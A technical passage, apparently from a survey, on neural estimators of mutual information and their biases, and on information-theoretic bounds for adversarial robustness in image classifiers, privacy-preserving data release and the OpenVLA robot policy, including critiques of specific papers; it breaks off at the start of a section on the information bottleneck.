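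## Estimating mutual information and the direction of its errors

Researchers normally have to estimate the mutual information between an altered image and its label from a sample of images. Counting how often each image occurs with each label doesn't work, because there are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a sample of 60,000 will rarely contain the same one twice. Each image then appears with only one label, so the estimate comes out as if the image determined the label, even when it doesn't. A useful estimator has to generalize from one image to another, and many recent ones train a neural network to do it.

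### Three neural estimators

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE all train a network, called a critic, that assigns a score $f(a,b)$ to each pair of values $(a,b)$. The training data include true pairs, in which $a$ and $b$ occurred together, and shuffled pairs, in which $b$ comes from a different true pair. The more $A$ and $B$ depend on each other, the easier it is to tell true pairs from shuffled ones.

*MINE* (2018) uses an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan. In nats,

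$$I(A;B) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f(a,b)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(a,b)}\big].$$

The inequality holds for every critic, so training adjusts the critic to maximize the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when $f$ is the logarithm of the ratio $p(a,b)/\big(p(a)p(b)\big)$ plus any constant.

When an attacker flips the fair bit 10% of the time, the bit and its observed value agree in 90% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs. The ratio of true to shuffled frequency is therefore 1.8 for pairs that agree and 0.2 for pairs that don't. A critic that outputs the logarithms of these ratios gives $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 - \ln 1 = 0.368$ nats, or 0.531 bits, which is the true mutual information. A critic based on 99% agreement outputs $\ln 1.98$ and $\ln 0.02$, and the formula gives only 0.323 bits.

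NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm of an average with a plain average:

$$I(A;B) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f(a,b)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(a,b)-1}\big].$$

The best critic is now 1 plus the logarithm of the ratio. Leaving out the 1 in the example lowers the result from 0.368 nats to almost zero.

InfoNCE works like a multiple-choice test. It takes a batch of $K$ true pairs and has the critic score each $a_i$ against all $K$ values of $b$, only one of which is its true partner:

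$$I(A;B) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \ln\frac{e^{f(a_i,b_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f(a_i,b_j)}}\right].$$

Poole, Ozair and colleagues proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that this estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate also cannot exceed $\ln K$ nats, because the true partner's term is part of the sum in the denominator, which keeps the fraction from exceeding $K$. With a batch of 64, the estimate is at most 6 bits, even if the true mutual information is higher.

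InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value does not exceed the estimator's ceiling. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show that if the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4, where the ceiling is 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. Even with a perfect critic, InfoNCE does not reach the true value at any finite batch size.

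### What a finite sample can establish

The three inequalities hold for exact averages, but an estimate uses sample averages. This removes the guarantee for MINE, whose estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds, as Poole and colleagues point out. The average of $e^f$ depends heavily on rare shuffled pairs with high scores. A sample that misses them makes the subtracted term too small and the estimate too high.

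Memorization can make the overestimate much larger. If the critic learns to score every true pair in its training sample at 50 and every shuffled pair at 0, the formula returns 50 nats, even when $A$ and $B$ are independent. Evaluating the critic on fresh pairs prevents this memorization error, but fresh samples can still miss the rare pairs. The overestimate disappears only with unlimited data. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) proves that MINE then gives a lower bound, because restricting the critic to neural networks can only reduce the maximum.

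On fresh samples, NWJ gives an unbiased estimate of its lower bound, but single estimates vary widely. According to *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), the estimator's variance with the best critic is at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$, where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats and $n$ is the number of shuffled samples. For 10 nats and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 4.7 nats.

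A better formula can't remove the difficulty, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose a method takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. If $N$ is at least 50, then on any distribution the method returns, with probability at least 96%, no more than

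$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

With 50,000 samples that is about 38 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

The proof constructs a decoy from a distribution over a huge number of values by keeping the $kN^2$ most common values, for a fixed $k$, and replacing the rest with $kN^2$ equally likely ones. The decoy has so few values that its entropy is at most $2\ln N$ plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A sample of size $N$ will rarely contain any of the less common values twice, and without such repeats the decoy looks just like the original. Since the method must return a small number for the decoy, it must usually return a small number for the original too. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate.

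This theorem matters for the information that a network's features contain about the whole input, which can reach hundreds of bits. Information about a label is usually too small for the theorem to matter, since with ten classes it is at most 2.3 nats (3.3 bits).

Samples alone don't give a useful upper bound either. If a coin toss decides the label each time an image occurs, the image carries no information about the label. If a single toss per image fixes its label permanently, the image carries 1 bit. A sample with no repeated images can't distinguish these cases, so an upper bound that holds in both must be at least 1 bit. A smaller upper bound requires an assumption about how labels or features depend on images.

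Some newer estimators avoid the limit on lower bounds, but their errors have no guaranteed direction. Ryu and colleagues modify InfoNCE by adding a case in which none of the candidates is the true partner. The critic then learns the ratio itself, and the estimate is the average of its logarithm over true pairs. Diffusion-based estimators such as MINDE compare how noise gradually changes true and shuffled pairs.

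*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on cases where the true value was known and found that no type was best throughout. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE worked with as few as 500 samples when the information was low, but couldn't measure high values. MINDE could, but it needed more data and tended to overestimate. *MMG* (2025) reports that MINDE's estimates are much too low on distributions with very high information, because its networks smooth over fine detail. Since the direction of the bias depends on the unknown distribution, an analyst can't correct for it.

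### Infinite information in deterministic networks

For many networks, the mutual information between the input $X$ and the features $Z$ is infinite. Suppose $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the network halves it. Each additional decimal digit of $Z$ reveals another digit of $X$, or about 3.32 bits, and $Z$ has infinitely many digits. Shrinking the range loses no information because exact arithmetic preserves differences of any size.

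*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) applies this to deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh or sigmoid. If the input is continuous, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite. If the input comes from a finite set, $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy of the input for almost every choice of weights, so training doesn't change it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to the leaky ReLU activation function. The result holds even for narrow layers, because a few numbers with unlimited precision can encode the whole input.

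Published studies nevertheless report finite values that rise and fall during training. Many sort each neuron's output into bins and calculate the information in the bin numbers. With $m$ bins per neuron and $d$ neurons, the result can't exceed $d\log_2 m$ bits, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes. In the halving example, 10 equal-width bins give 3.32 bits and 1,000 give 9.97 bits for the same network and inputs.

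Goldfeld and colleagues repeated one such study on a set of 4,096 equally likely inputs. With large bins, the estimate changed during training. As the bins shrank, it approached a constant $\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$ nats, the entropy of the inputs. The changes therefore came from the binning, but they did reflect a real effect of training. The network was moving inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them fell into the same bin.

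Adding random noise to the features also makes the information finite, but the noise level then determines its value. A Gaussian feature with variance 1 carries 3.33 bits through noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.64 bits when the standard deviation is 0.01. The value is correct for a network that actually runs with that noise, but an analyst who adds noise only for the calculation is measuring a different network from the one in use. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with and without noise, and found that a little noise did not reduce accuracy. The networks made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of 0.05.

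Even with real noise, estimating mutual information takes many samples. For one of the small networks Goldfeld and colleagues studied, guaranteeing an average error of about 0.8 nats would in theory have required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more didn't change the result.

Underestimating mutual information affects the limit that Zhu and colleagues derived from the information between input and features. If that information is infinite, the limit doesn't constrain the error, but a finite estimate can make it look as if it does. Because a batch of 64 caps InfoNCE estimates at 6 bits, the limit with 1,000 classes becomes an error of at least $1-(6+1)/9.97$, or about 30%, for every network, including one that makes no errors. Information about the label doesn't have this problem, because it can't exceed the label's entropy.

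### Which direction is safe

Whether an estimate may be too high or too low depends on the conclusion an analyst wants to draw from it.

| Use | What the analyst estimates | Safe error |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that a defence hides a secret | Information about the secret in the released data or the model's replies | Too high |
| Certify that accurate classification remains possible under attack | Least information about the label that any permitted attack leaves | Too low |
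| Prove an impossibility bound | Information about the label that one permitted attack leaves | Too high |
| Confirm an inequality $A \le B$ | Both sides | $A$ too high, $B$ too low |
| Show that $A \le B$ fails | Both sides | $A$ too low, $B$ too high |

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE target lower bounds on mutual information, but an impossibility bound requires an upper bound. For example, the critic that assumed 99% agreement gives an estimate of 0.323 bits, which would put the lowest possible log loss for the fair bit at $1-0.323=0.677$ bits, when the true minimum is 0.469. The overconfident classifier in the earlier table has a loss of exactly 0.677 bits, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that it can't be improved.

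When mutual information is used to certify that accurate classification remains possible, the estimate should err low, and it must also cover the worst permitted attack. The attacks an analyst tries may leave more information than the worst one does, so even a careful estimate for each of them can be too high for the certificate.

An upper bound is available when the network adds noise with a known distribution. The analyst then knows $p(z\mid x)$, the distribution of the features for each input, and can use a formula that Poole and colleagues describe:

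$$I(X;Z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q\big)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is any guess at the overall distribution of the features, and a bad guess only raises the upper bound. For a Gaussian signal of variance 1 with noise of variance 0.25, the true mutual information is 1.16 bits. Guessing a feature variance of 2 instead of the correct 1.25 gives a bound of 1.23 bits. By the data processing inequality, the bound also limits how much information the features contain about the label, so it can support an impossibility bound for any classifier that sees only those features. The average over inputs is still estimated from a sample, so the bound needs a margin for sampling error.

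Estimation bias in favour of an inequality can hide violations of it. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, argues that estimation bias only widens the slack in a bound for robot policies. This also means that a test that finds no violations is weaker evidence for the bound.

### A defence that measured its own leakage

Companies that collect voice recordings or sensor data may want to remove private attributes, such as gender, while keeping the rest useful. Many methods jointly train one network to alter the data $X$ into a released version $X'$ and another, the defender's adversary, to predict the private attribute $S$ from $X'$. The first network learns to make the second one fail. *PASS* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) explains why the adversary's failure is poor evidence of privacy.

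The defender estimates the leakage as the entropy of the attribute minus the adversary's log loss. Let $P(s\mid x')$ be the true posterior and $P_\phi(s\mid x')$ the adversary's guess. The adversary is a classifier like any other, so the identity for log loss gives

$$\underbrace{I_\phi(X';S)}_{\text{leakage the defender measures}} = \; I(X';S) - \mathbb{E}_{X'}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid X')\,\|\,P_\phi(\cdot\mid X')\big)\Big].$$

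The defender therefore underestimates the leakage unless its adversary is perfect. For example, if the released data reveal a fair binary attribute with 90% reliability, they leak 0.531 bits, but a defender whose adversary always assigns 50% probability to each value will estimate zero.

Training makes this worse. The first network lowers the measured leakage either by removing information or by confusing this particular adversary, and the defender can't tell which from the measurement. Chen and colleagues call the remaining leakage potentially unbounded, but it can't exceed the entropy of the attribute. For a binary attribute that is at most 1 bit, though a leak of a full bit would reveal the attribute completely.

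Their Probing Attack exploits the shortfall without any special technique. The attacker passes data with known attributes through the finished defence, collects the altered versions, and trains a new classifier on them. The attack is adaptive because the classifier learns from the defence's outputs. The attacker needs query access and labelled data, and in the standard test had the defender's training set.

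Chen and colleagues tested six earlier methods on Motion Sense, a set of motion-sensor recordings, with the goal of hiding gender and identity while keeping the type of activity recognizable. They scaled each classifier's accuracy so that 0% is no better than always guessing the most common answer and 100% is the accuracy possible on unaltered data. On gender, the defenders' own adversaries scored between 0% and 18%, while newly trained attackers scored between 56% and 66%. On identity, the ranges were 0% to 7% and 31% to 50%. Against one method, GAP, the defender's own adversaries scored 0% on both attributes, but the new attackers scored 64% on gender and 50% on identity.

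The same attack was about as effective or more so on other data. Against five of the six methods, it scored 69% to 89% on the gender of speakers in voice recordings. It scored only 13% against GAP, but GAP had also destroyed most of the useful content, as a classifier for the spoken digit scored only 21%. On photographs of faces, the attack scored between 83% and nearly 100% against all six methods.

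Chen and colleagues propose a replacement, PASS, that trains without an adversary. It replaces each record with one of 4,096 stored records, drawn at random with probabilities that a network learns. On average and up to a known constant, its training loss is an upper bound on the quantity it should minimize, so the loss errs in the safe direction. But that quantity combines leakage with usefulness, so a low loss doesn't guarantee low leakage. Under the Probing Attack, PASS scored 0% on both private attributes in Motion Sense and on gender in the voice recordings, and 5% on gender in the photographs.

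Records can leak information even when the attacker scores 0%. Suppose 70% of people have a certain attribute, and the released records come in two equally common kinds. 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second come from people who have the attribute. The best attacker is right 70% of the time, the same as someone who ignores the records, and so scores 0%. The records still carry 0.147 bits of information about the attribute.

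## The bounds set against measured attacks on classifiers and robot policies

Zhu and colleagues were among the first to directly compare an information bound with a measured attack. They estimated how much information several image networks keep under attack, used the estimates to calculate limits on accuracy, and then attacked the same networks.

### A limit on accuracy from the information in features

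A representation $g$ is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. An attacker may move every input by at most $\epsilon$, and this replaces the input $X$ with $X'$. The representation vulnerability is the largest drop that such an attack can cause in the information between the network's input and its features:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'}\,\big[I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\big].$$

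The ordinary information $I(X;g(X))$ minus the vulnerability is the least information about the input that a permitted attack can leave in the features. Zhu and colleagues use this difference in the lower limit on adversarial error that they derive from the common form of Fano's inequality. For a given amount of ordinary information, a more vulnerable representation therefore has a higher minimum adversarial error.

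A high vulnerability rules out robust classifiers, but the connection between lost information and errors can be weak. Zhu and colleagues work out a case with two equally common Gaussian classes and a single feature that records which side of a boundary the input falls on. If $G$ is the amount by which the attack raises the error, and $h$ is the binary entropy, their calculation leads to

$$1 - h\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{G}{2}\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) \;\le\; 1 - h\big(\tfrac12 - G\big)$$

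in bits. (The printed theorem has the two outer expressions the wrong way round.) For the Gaussian classes in the earlier example, centred at −1 and 1, the attack raises the error from 15.9% to 30.9%, but the vulnerability is only 0.043 bits.

The two numbers come from different attacks. To remove information, the attacker pushes every input in the same direction, which raises the share of inputs on one side of the boundary from 50% to 62%. To cause errors, the attacker pushes inputs from each class towards the other class. The feature still takes each of its two values half the time, so it carries a full bit about the altered input, but it is wrong about the class twice as often as before.

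### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Finding the least information an attack can leave requires searching over attacks and estimating mutual information at the same time. Zhu and colleagues alternate between the two tasks:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and a MINE critic, the network that scores pairs of inputs and features.
2. Hold the critic fixed and use PGD to move each image within its ball so as to lower the information estimate.
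3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the critic to raise the estimate.
4. Repeat with new batches, keep the critic that gave the highest estimate, and run step 2 again on test images.

The CIFAR-10 experiments allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255 and used seven PGD steps. The features were the logits, the ten scores that a network converts to probabilities. The network designs were VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and a small convolutional network. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by PGD.

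For the ordinary networks, the estimated information under attack was close to zero. This gave an accuracy limit of about 30%, while the measured accuracy was close to zero. For the adversarially trained networks, the limit was about 75% and the measured accuracy about 50%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bound is reasonably tight.

Much of the first gap comes from the common form of Fano's inequality, which allows an accuracy of 30.1% on ten classes even when no information is left. The sharper form allows only 10%. The last ten points are the difference between the best possible classifier on these features and the network's own. An attacker who knows the network can make it wrong on nearly every image, which is worse than guessing.

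The sharper form lowers the limit less when more information survives the attack. The highest estimate under attack was 1.08 nats, for an adversarially trained DenseNet, which gives an accuracy limit of 77.0% in the common form and about 71.5% in the sharper form. The sharper form would lower the typical limit of 75% to about 70%, closing only a fifth of the gap to the measured 50%.

Some of the remaining gap comes from using information about the whole input instead of information about the label, and the classifier on top may also make poor use of the features. However, seven steps of PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the true accuracy under attack may be below 50% and the true gap wider than 25 points.

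### Whether the estimate itself can be right

These limits assume that the information estimates are accurate, but the networks are deterministic. If 10,000 test images produce 10,000 different lists of logits, the mutual information on that set is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, far above the 1.61 nats (2.32 bits) at which the limit becomes empty. The attacker can lower it only by making different images produce exactly the same logits. The true bound for these networks is therefore probably empty, and the reported limits come from a critic that doesn't detect fine differences between logits.

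The paper's own accuracies show that its information estimates were too low. Without an attack, the estimates for ordinary networks reached at most 1.25 nats. But an ordinary network with the small convolutional design classified 86.3% of unaltered images correctly. By the sharper form of Fano's inequality, a network can reach that accuracy on ten equally common classes only if its output carries at least 1.60 nats about the label, and therefore at least as much about the image. Even the common form requires 1.29 nats. Underestimates are unsafe in an impossibility bound because they can make it rule out achievable performance. The 75% is an estimated limit, not a proved one, so its distance from 50% doesn't measure the slack in the theorem.

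The estimates may still be useful, including as training targets, even if they are wrong by a nat or more. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, a lower estimated vulnerability went with a smaller loss of accuracy under attack. Zhu and colleagues also trained a representation without labels to keep as much estimated information as possible under attack, then adversarially trained a small classifier on top of it. This gave 31.5% accuracy under attack. The same procedure gave 15.1% when they trained the representation to keep information about unaltered images only. A network trained with labels and adversarial training throughout reached 40.5%.

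### Comparing networks with an exact optimum

Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the estimation problem by treating a finite set of images as the whole distribution. They build a conflict graph, in which an edge joins two images of different classes if the attacker can make them identical, and use it to compute the exact minimum of the adversarial log loss. They apply this method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10, where the two classes are cats and horses.

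A general-purpose solver is slow on graphs with 10,000 images. The purpose-built algorithm first assumes that every image in a class should get the same probability of a correct answer. It then solves a linear program, which either confirms the assumption or splits the images into those that should get a higher probability and those that should get a lower one. It repeats this on each part until every assumption is confirmed. On CIFAR-10 it ran up to 3,000 times faster than the general-purpose solver.

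The attacker's budget $\epsilon$ here is a straight-line distance, so two images conflict if they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The lowest possible loss stays at zero until $\epsilon$ reaches about 3.0 on MNIST and about 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, which moves the image by at most 1.74. Some classifier would therefore make no errors on these cats and horses under any attack within that budget, so overlap between the classes doesn't explain the errors of real networks on this pair.

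Such a classifier might do badly on new images, because it only has to separate the images in the set. A larger set contains more conflicts, so the calculated minimum rose with the number of images. On average, the minimum for a sample is at most the minimum for the population, because a classifier can adapt to the particular sample. Bhagoji and colleagues illustrated the difference with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, for which they could compute both values. At small budgets the samples had no conflicts, although the underlying distributions overlapped. The gap grew with the dimension. This error is in the safe direction for an impossibility bound, unlike the error in MINE's estimates, but it can make the bound very weak for high-dimensional images.

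At larger budgets, the minimum is high enough to compare with trained networks. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and measured its loss with AutoAttack. On the Fashion-MNIST training images the results were as follows, in nats:

| | $\epsilon = 4.6$ | $\epsilon = 5.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | 0.305 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
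| Adversarial training with clipped soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |

A classifier that always assigns 50% to each class has a loss of 0.693 nats, so the data account for most of the loss at these budgets. The network adds at least 0.044 nats at the smaller budget and at least 0.050 at the larger. The true excess could be higher because AutoAttack searches for misclassifications, not for the largest log loss.

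The last row shows that part of the excess comes from the training targets. In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 1, even when the attacker can turn the image into one of the other class. Soft labels use the probability that the optimal classifier would give instead. For some images this is below one half, so Bhagoji and colleagues set a minimum for the correct class's probability, which they call clipping. Training with clipped soft labels removed about half of the excess at the smaller budget and nearly two thirds at the larger. A much deeper network, with 101 layers, also lowered the loss at $\epsilon = 5.0$, from 0.45 to 0.42. They also tried more than 15 activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies between layers, but these made no significant difference.

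The gap was far larger on CIFAR-10, and far larger for classification error than for log loss. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found a large gap for classification error, possibly because networks train on log loss instead of on errors. But the networks also miss the optimum for log loss, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

### More than two classes

For classification error, the program becomes linear. The optimal classifier maximizes $\sum_v p_v q_v$, where $q_v$ is the probability that it classifies image $v$ correctly and $p_v$ is that image's share of the data. With two classes, some optimal solution has every $q_v$ equal to 0 or 1, so the classifier doesn't need to randomize.

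With three or more classes, pairs of images no longer describe all the conflicts. Bhagoji and colleagues outline an extension in which an edge can join several images, at most one from each class, if the attacker can make them all identical. In the earlier example of three points from three classes, where the attacker can make any two identical but never all three, conditions on pairs are enough and give the minimum error of 50%. If the attacker can also make all three identical, the condition becomes $q_1+q_2+q_3\le 1$ and the minimum error is 67%. Using only the conditions on pairs would still give 50%, which is a valid lower bound but too low.

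The optimization stays convex with more classes, but the fast algorithm no longer applies. It takes less computation to find the optimum for pairs of classes, or for one class against the rest, and derive a lower limit for the full problem from these results.

These conditions express real trade-offs because a classifier can set either $q_1$ or $q_2$ to 1, but not both if the two images conflict. Any claim that two good properties compete requires a joint condition of this kind.

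### A bound for robot policies

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction into a robot movement. OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, completes about 95% of one group of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation problems. Earlier researchers found that its success rate fell below 5% under PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 16/255. In May 2026, Tai proposed a bound meant to show that such a model can't be both fully capable and fully robust.

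Let $A^*$ be the action an expert takes in a given situation, $A$ the model's action on the unaltered image $X$, and $\tilde A$ its action on the altered image $\tilde X = X + \delta$. The bound is

$$\underbrace{I(A^*;A)}_{\text{capability}} + \underbrace{I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \;\le\; \underbrace{H(A^*) + I(X;\tilde X)}_{\text{budget}}.$$

Capability is the information the model's action contains about the expert's action. Robustness is the information the action under attack contains about the action without an attack, minus a penalty for what the action reveals about the perturbation. Tai adds this penalty so that a model that merely copies the perturbation into its actions gets no credit.

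The proof has three steps:

1. The model's action can't contain more information about the expert's action than the expert's action has entropy, so $I(A^*;A) \le H(A^*)$.
2. The model computes $A$ from $X$ and $\tilde A$ from $\tilde X$. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives $I(A;\tilde A) \le I(X;\tilde X)$.
3. Mutual information is never negative, so the deduction can only lower the left-hand side.

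Adding the three inequalities gives the result. The argument is correct for any model with a finite set of actions, and Tai extends it to continuous actions by rounding them. OpenVLA already rounds each of its seven action values to one of 256 levels.

### Two separate limits

Tai's proof doesn't support the paper's conclusion that any change to a model must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. The proof bounds capability by one quantity and robustness by another, then adds the two bounds. If a student can score at most 50 points on each of two exams, the total can't exceed 100, but that doesn't mean a higher score on one exam must lower the score on the other.

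The paper's Proposition 1 describes a model that reaches the limits on capability and robustness at once, so those limits don't force a trade-off between the two. The expert's action is the input itself, the model copies its input, and the perturbation is independent of the input. If the input is a fair bit that an attacker flips 10% of the time, capability is 1 bit, robustness is 0.531 bits, and their sum equals the budget of 1.531 bits. The proposition is also evidence that the bound is tight, which is how Tai presents it.

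In practice, though, adversarial training in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhu and colleagues raised the small network's accuracy under attack from almost zero to 40.5% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 86.3% to 70.7%. This shows a tradeoff for that network and training method, but the robot-policy bound doesn't explain it. To explain it, a bound would have to limit the sum to less than the two separate limits added together, at least for some class of tasks or attacks.

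The budget depends on the model, contrary to Tai's claim. A white-box attacker chooses the perturbation by studying the model, so a different model leads to a different $\tilde X$ and possibly a different value of $I(X;\tilde X)$.

### Checks that could not fail

Tai reports checking the bound 308 times and finding no violations. Of these checks, 252 use a simplified model with Gaussian variables that has exact formulas. Another 48 test OpenVLA under PGD, covering four groups of LIBERO tasks, four attack budgets and three random seeds. Four use Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and four follow the model over ten successive steps.

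A correct proof doesn't need experimental support, but a check that is able to fail could reveal a mistake in the proof, the estimates or the code. In the 48 OpenVLA checks, capability and robustness together came to between 3.6 and 10.6 nats. The theorem's budget for this sum averaged 5,996 nats at the smallest attack budget and 2,914 at the largest. A false theorem with a budget a hundred times smaller would also have passed all 48 checks.

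Tai's estimation method also limits how large the left-hand side can be. The capability estimate sorts each of the seven action values into 256 bins, so it can't exceed $7\ln 256$, or 38.8 nats. The robustness estimate uses 16 bins, so it can't exceed $7\ln 16$, or 19.4 nats. The largest possible total is about 58 nats, a fiftieth of the average budget under the strongest attack. A model would therefore have satisfied the bound whether it always copied the expert or moved the robot at random.

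Tai acknowledges that the bound is loose and offers a tighter version. OpenVLA passes the image through an encoder $\phi$, a fixed network that produces 2,176 features, and the image affects the action only through these features. The data processing inequality therefore lets $I(\phi(X);\phi(\tilde X))$ replace $I(X;\tilde X)$. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, this reduces the slack from roughly 4,000 nats to 79–134 nats according to one passage of the paper and 76–138 according to another. The values in its tables give 78–138.

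Even this version can't be violated, because the estimates on the left can't exceed 58 nats and the smallest encoder budget in the tables is about 64, for one group of tasks under the strongest attack. The true budget might be much lower. For one group of tasks, a separate InfoNCE estimate put the encoder term at 4.6 nats or more, where the upper figure was 87.1. But the estimator couldn't return more than 4.85 nats, so the result gives little indication of where the true value lies between 4.6 and 87.1.

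Another 144 checks, on OpenVLA and two models that produce actions in different ways, tested whether estimated robustness is at most estimated capability. For these checks, Tai defined capability as the entropy of the model's own actions. The inequality then follows from the definition of mutual information, because a variable cannot share more information with another than its own entropy.

The comparison with the conflict-graph optimum is a more demanding test because the measured loss, 0.349 nats, was close to the lowest possible loss, 0.305 nats. An error of 0.05 nats in the calculation or the measurement could have put the measured loss below the calculated minimum, which would have exposed the mistake.

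### What the robustness estimate measures

The reported robustness values also have a problem, because OpenVLA's action is a fixed function of its input. If an attack changes every image differently, the perturbation identifies the image and therefore the action, so $I(A;\delta)$ equals the entropy of the action. Robustness as the theorem defines it is then zero or negative, however well the model resists the attack.

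Tai replaces $\delta$ in the deduction with a single number, the size of the largest pixel change. PGD usually drives this to the permitted maximum on every image, and a constant carries no information, so the estimated deduction was practically zero. The substitution can't produce a false pass, because a smaller deduction raises the left-hand side. But the positive values in the tables don't estimate the quantity in the theorem as a result.

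They also don't follow the model's behaviour. On one group of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial, Tai ran OpenVLA in simulation under attacks of increasing size:

| Largest pixel change | Estimated robustness (nats) | Tasks completed | Encoder slack (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 | 5 of 6 | 206 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 | 4 of 6 | 152 |
| 8/255 | 1.37 | 2 of 6 | 105 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 0 of 6 | 76 |

The estimated robustness rose as the model went from completing most tasks to completing none, though each row covers only six attempts. The estimates may be mostly sampling error. Each comes from 200 images, and Tai set any negative result for one of the seven action values to zero, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Two other estimators gave negative values for the same quantity even with 2,000 images, and Tai concludes in the paper's appendix that the true value is near zero.

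The table can't show a trade-off between robustness and capability in either direction, because it gives all five policies the same capability, 7.54 nats. The five include a version of OpenVLA whose weights had been changed by adversarial fine-tuning. For changes of up to 8/255, that version's estimated robustness was 0.16 nats, lower than the original's 1.37.

### When the perturbation depends on the image

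The budget in these checks depends on $I(X;\tilde X)$, which nobody can measure directly for images with 49,152 values. Tai uses a formula for Gaussian channels:

$$I(X;\tilde X) \;\le\; \sum_i \tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the images along independent directions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the perturbation. The formula is an upper bound if the perturbation is Gaussian noise that has the same variance in every direction and is independent of the image. PGD computes its perturbation from the image, so neither the Gaussian assumption nor independence holds.

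If the perturbation depends on $X$, the formula can fail completely. Let $X$ be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the attacker add 0.5 if it is positive and subtract 0.5 if it is negative. The perturbation has variance 0.25, so the formula gives an upper bound of $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.80$ nats. But moving the altered number 0.5 back towards zero recovers $X$ exactly, and because $X$ is continuous, the altered number contains an infinite amount of information about it.

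Tai argues that the formula also covers adaptive attacks, because it limits the capacity of the whole set of permitted perturbations. But that set includes $\delta = 0$, which leaves the image unchanged and gives $I(X;\tilde X) = H(X)$. Any attack that always changes a given image in the same way and never makes two different images identical gives the same value. For these attacks, the budget is $H(A^*) + H(X)$ at every attack size, so the claim that larger attacks shrink it doesn't hold.

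The theorem still holds because it uses the true value of $I(X;\tilde X)$, but the numerical budgets for OpenVLA are not proved upper limits. The encoder version has the same weakness because it applies the same formula to the features.

The formula also makes slack a poor measure of a defence, although Tai recommends reporting it. Compressing each altered image as a JPEG removes part of the perturbation before it reaches the encoder. This reduces $\sigma^2$, which raises the formula's value. With changes of up to 8/255, the encoder term grew from 87.1 to 155.6 nats, while estimated robustness fell slightly, from 1.37 to 1.26. Tai therefore warns against ranking defences by slack alone and suggests using it to find out which part of a model a defence affects.

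The negative correlation that Tai reports between encoder slack and the share of tasks completed comes from a term left out of the slack for runs without an attack. The correlation is −0.84 across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, each with and without an attack. The runs without an attack have slacks of only 16 to 23 nats, which equal $H(A^*)$ minus capability and robustness, with nothing added for $I(\phi(X);\phi(\tilde X))$. That term should be largest without an attack, because the two images are then identical. Including it would give these successful runs more slack than the attacked ones and make the correlation positive. Across the four attack sizes on LIBERO-Spatial, where the calculation does include the term, the correlation is already positive, at 0.96.

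## Compressed representations and the robustness claimed for them

Zhu and colleagues trained a representation to keep information about its input under attack. Many other defences instead train a network to discard information about the input, on the argument that an attacker can't exploit details the network ignores. Early papers on these defences reported robustness without adversarial training and with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, but most of that robustness later disappeared under stronger attacks.

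### The information bottleneck and its trainable versions

Let $Z$ be the features that a network computes from an input $X$ in order to predict the label $Y$. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, looks for features that solve

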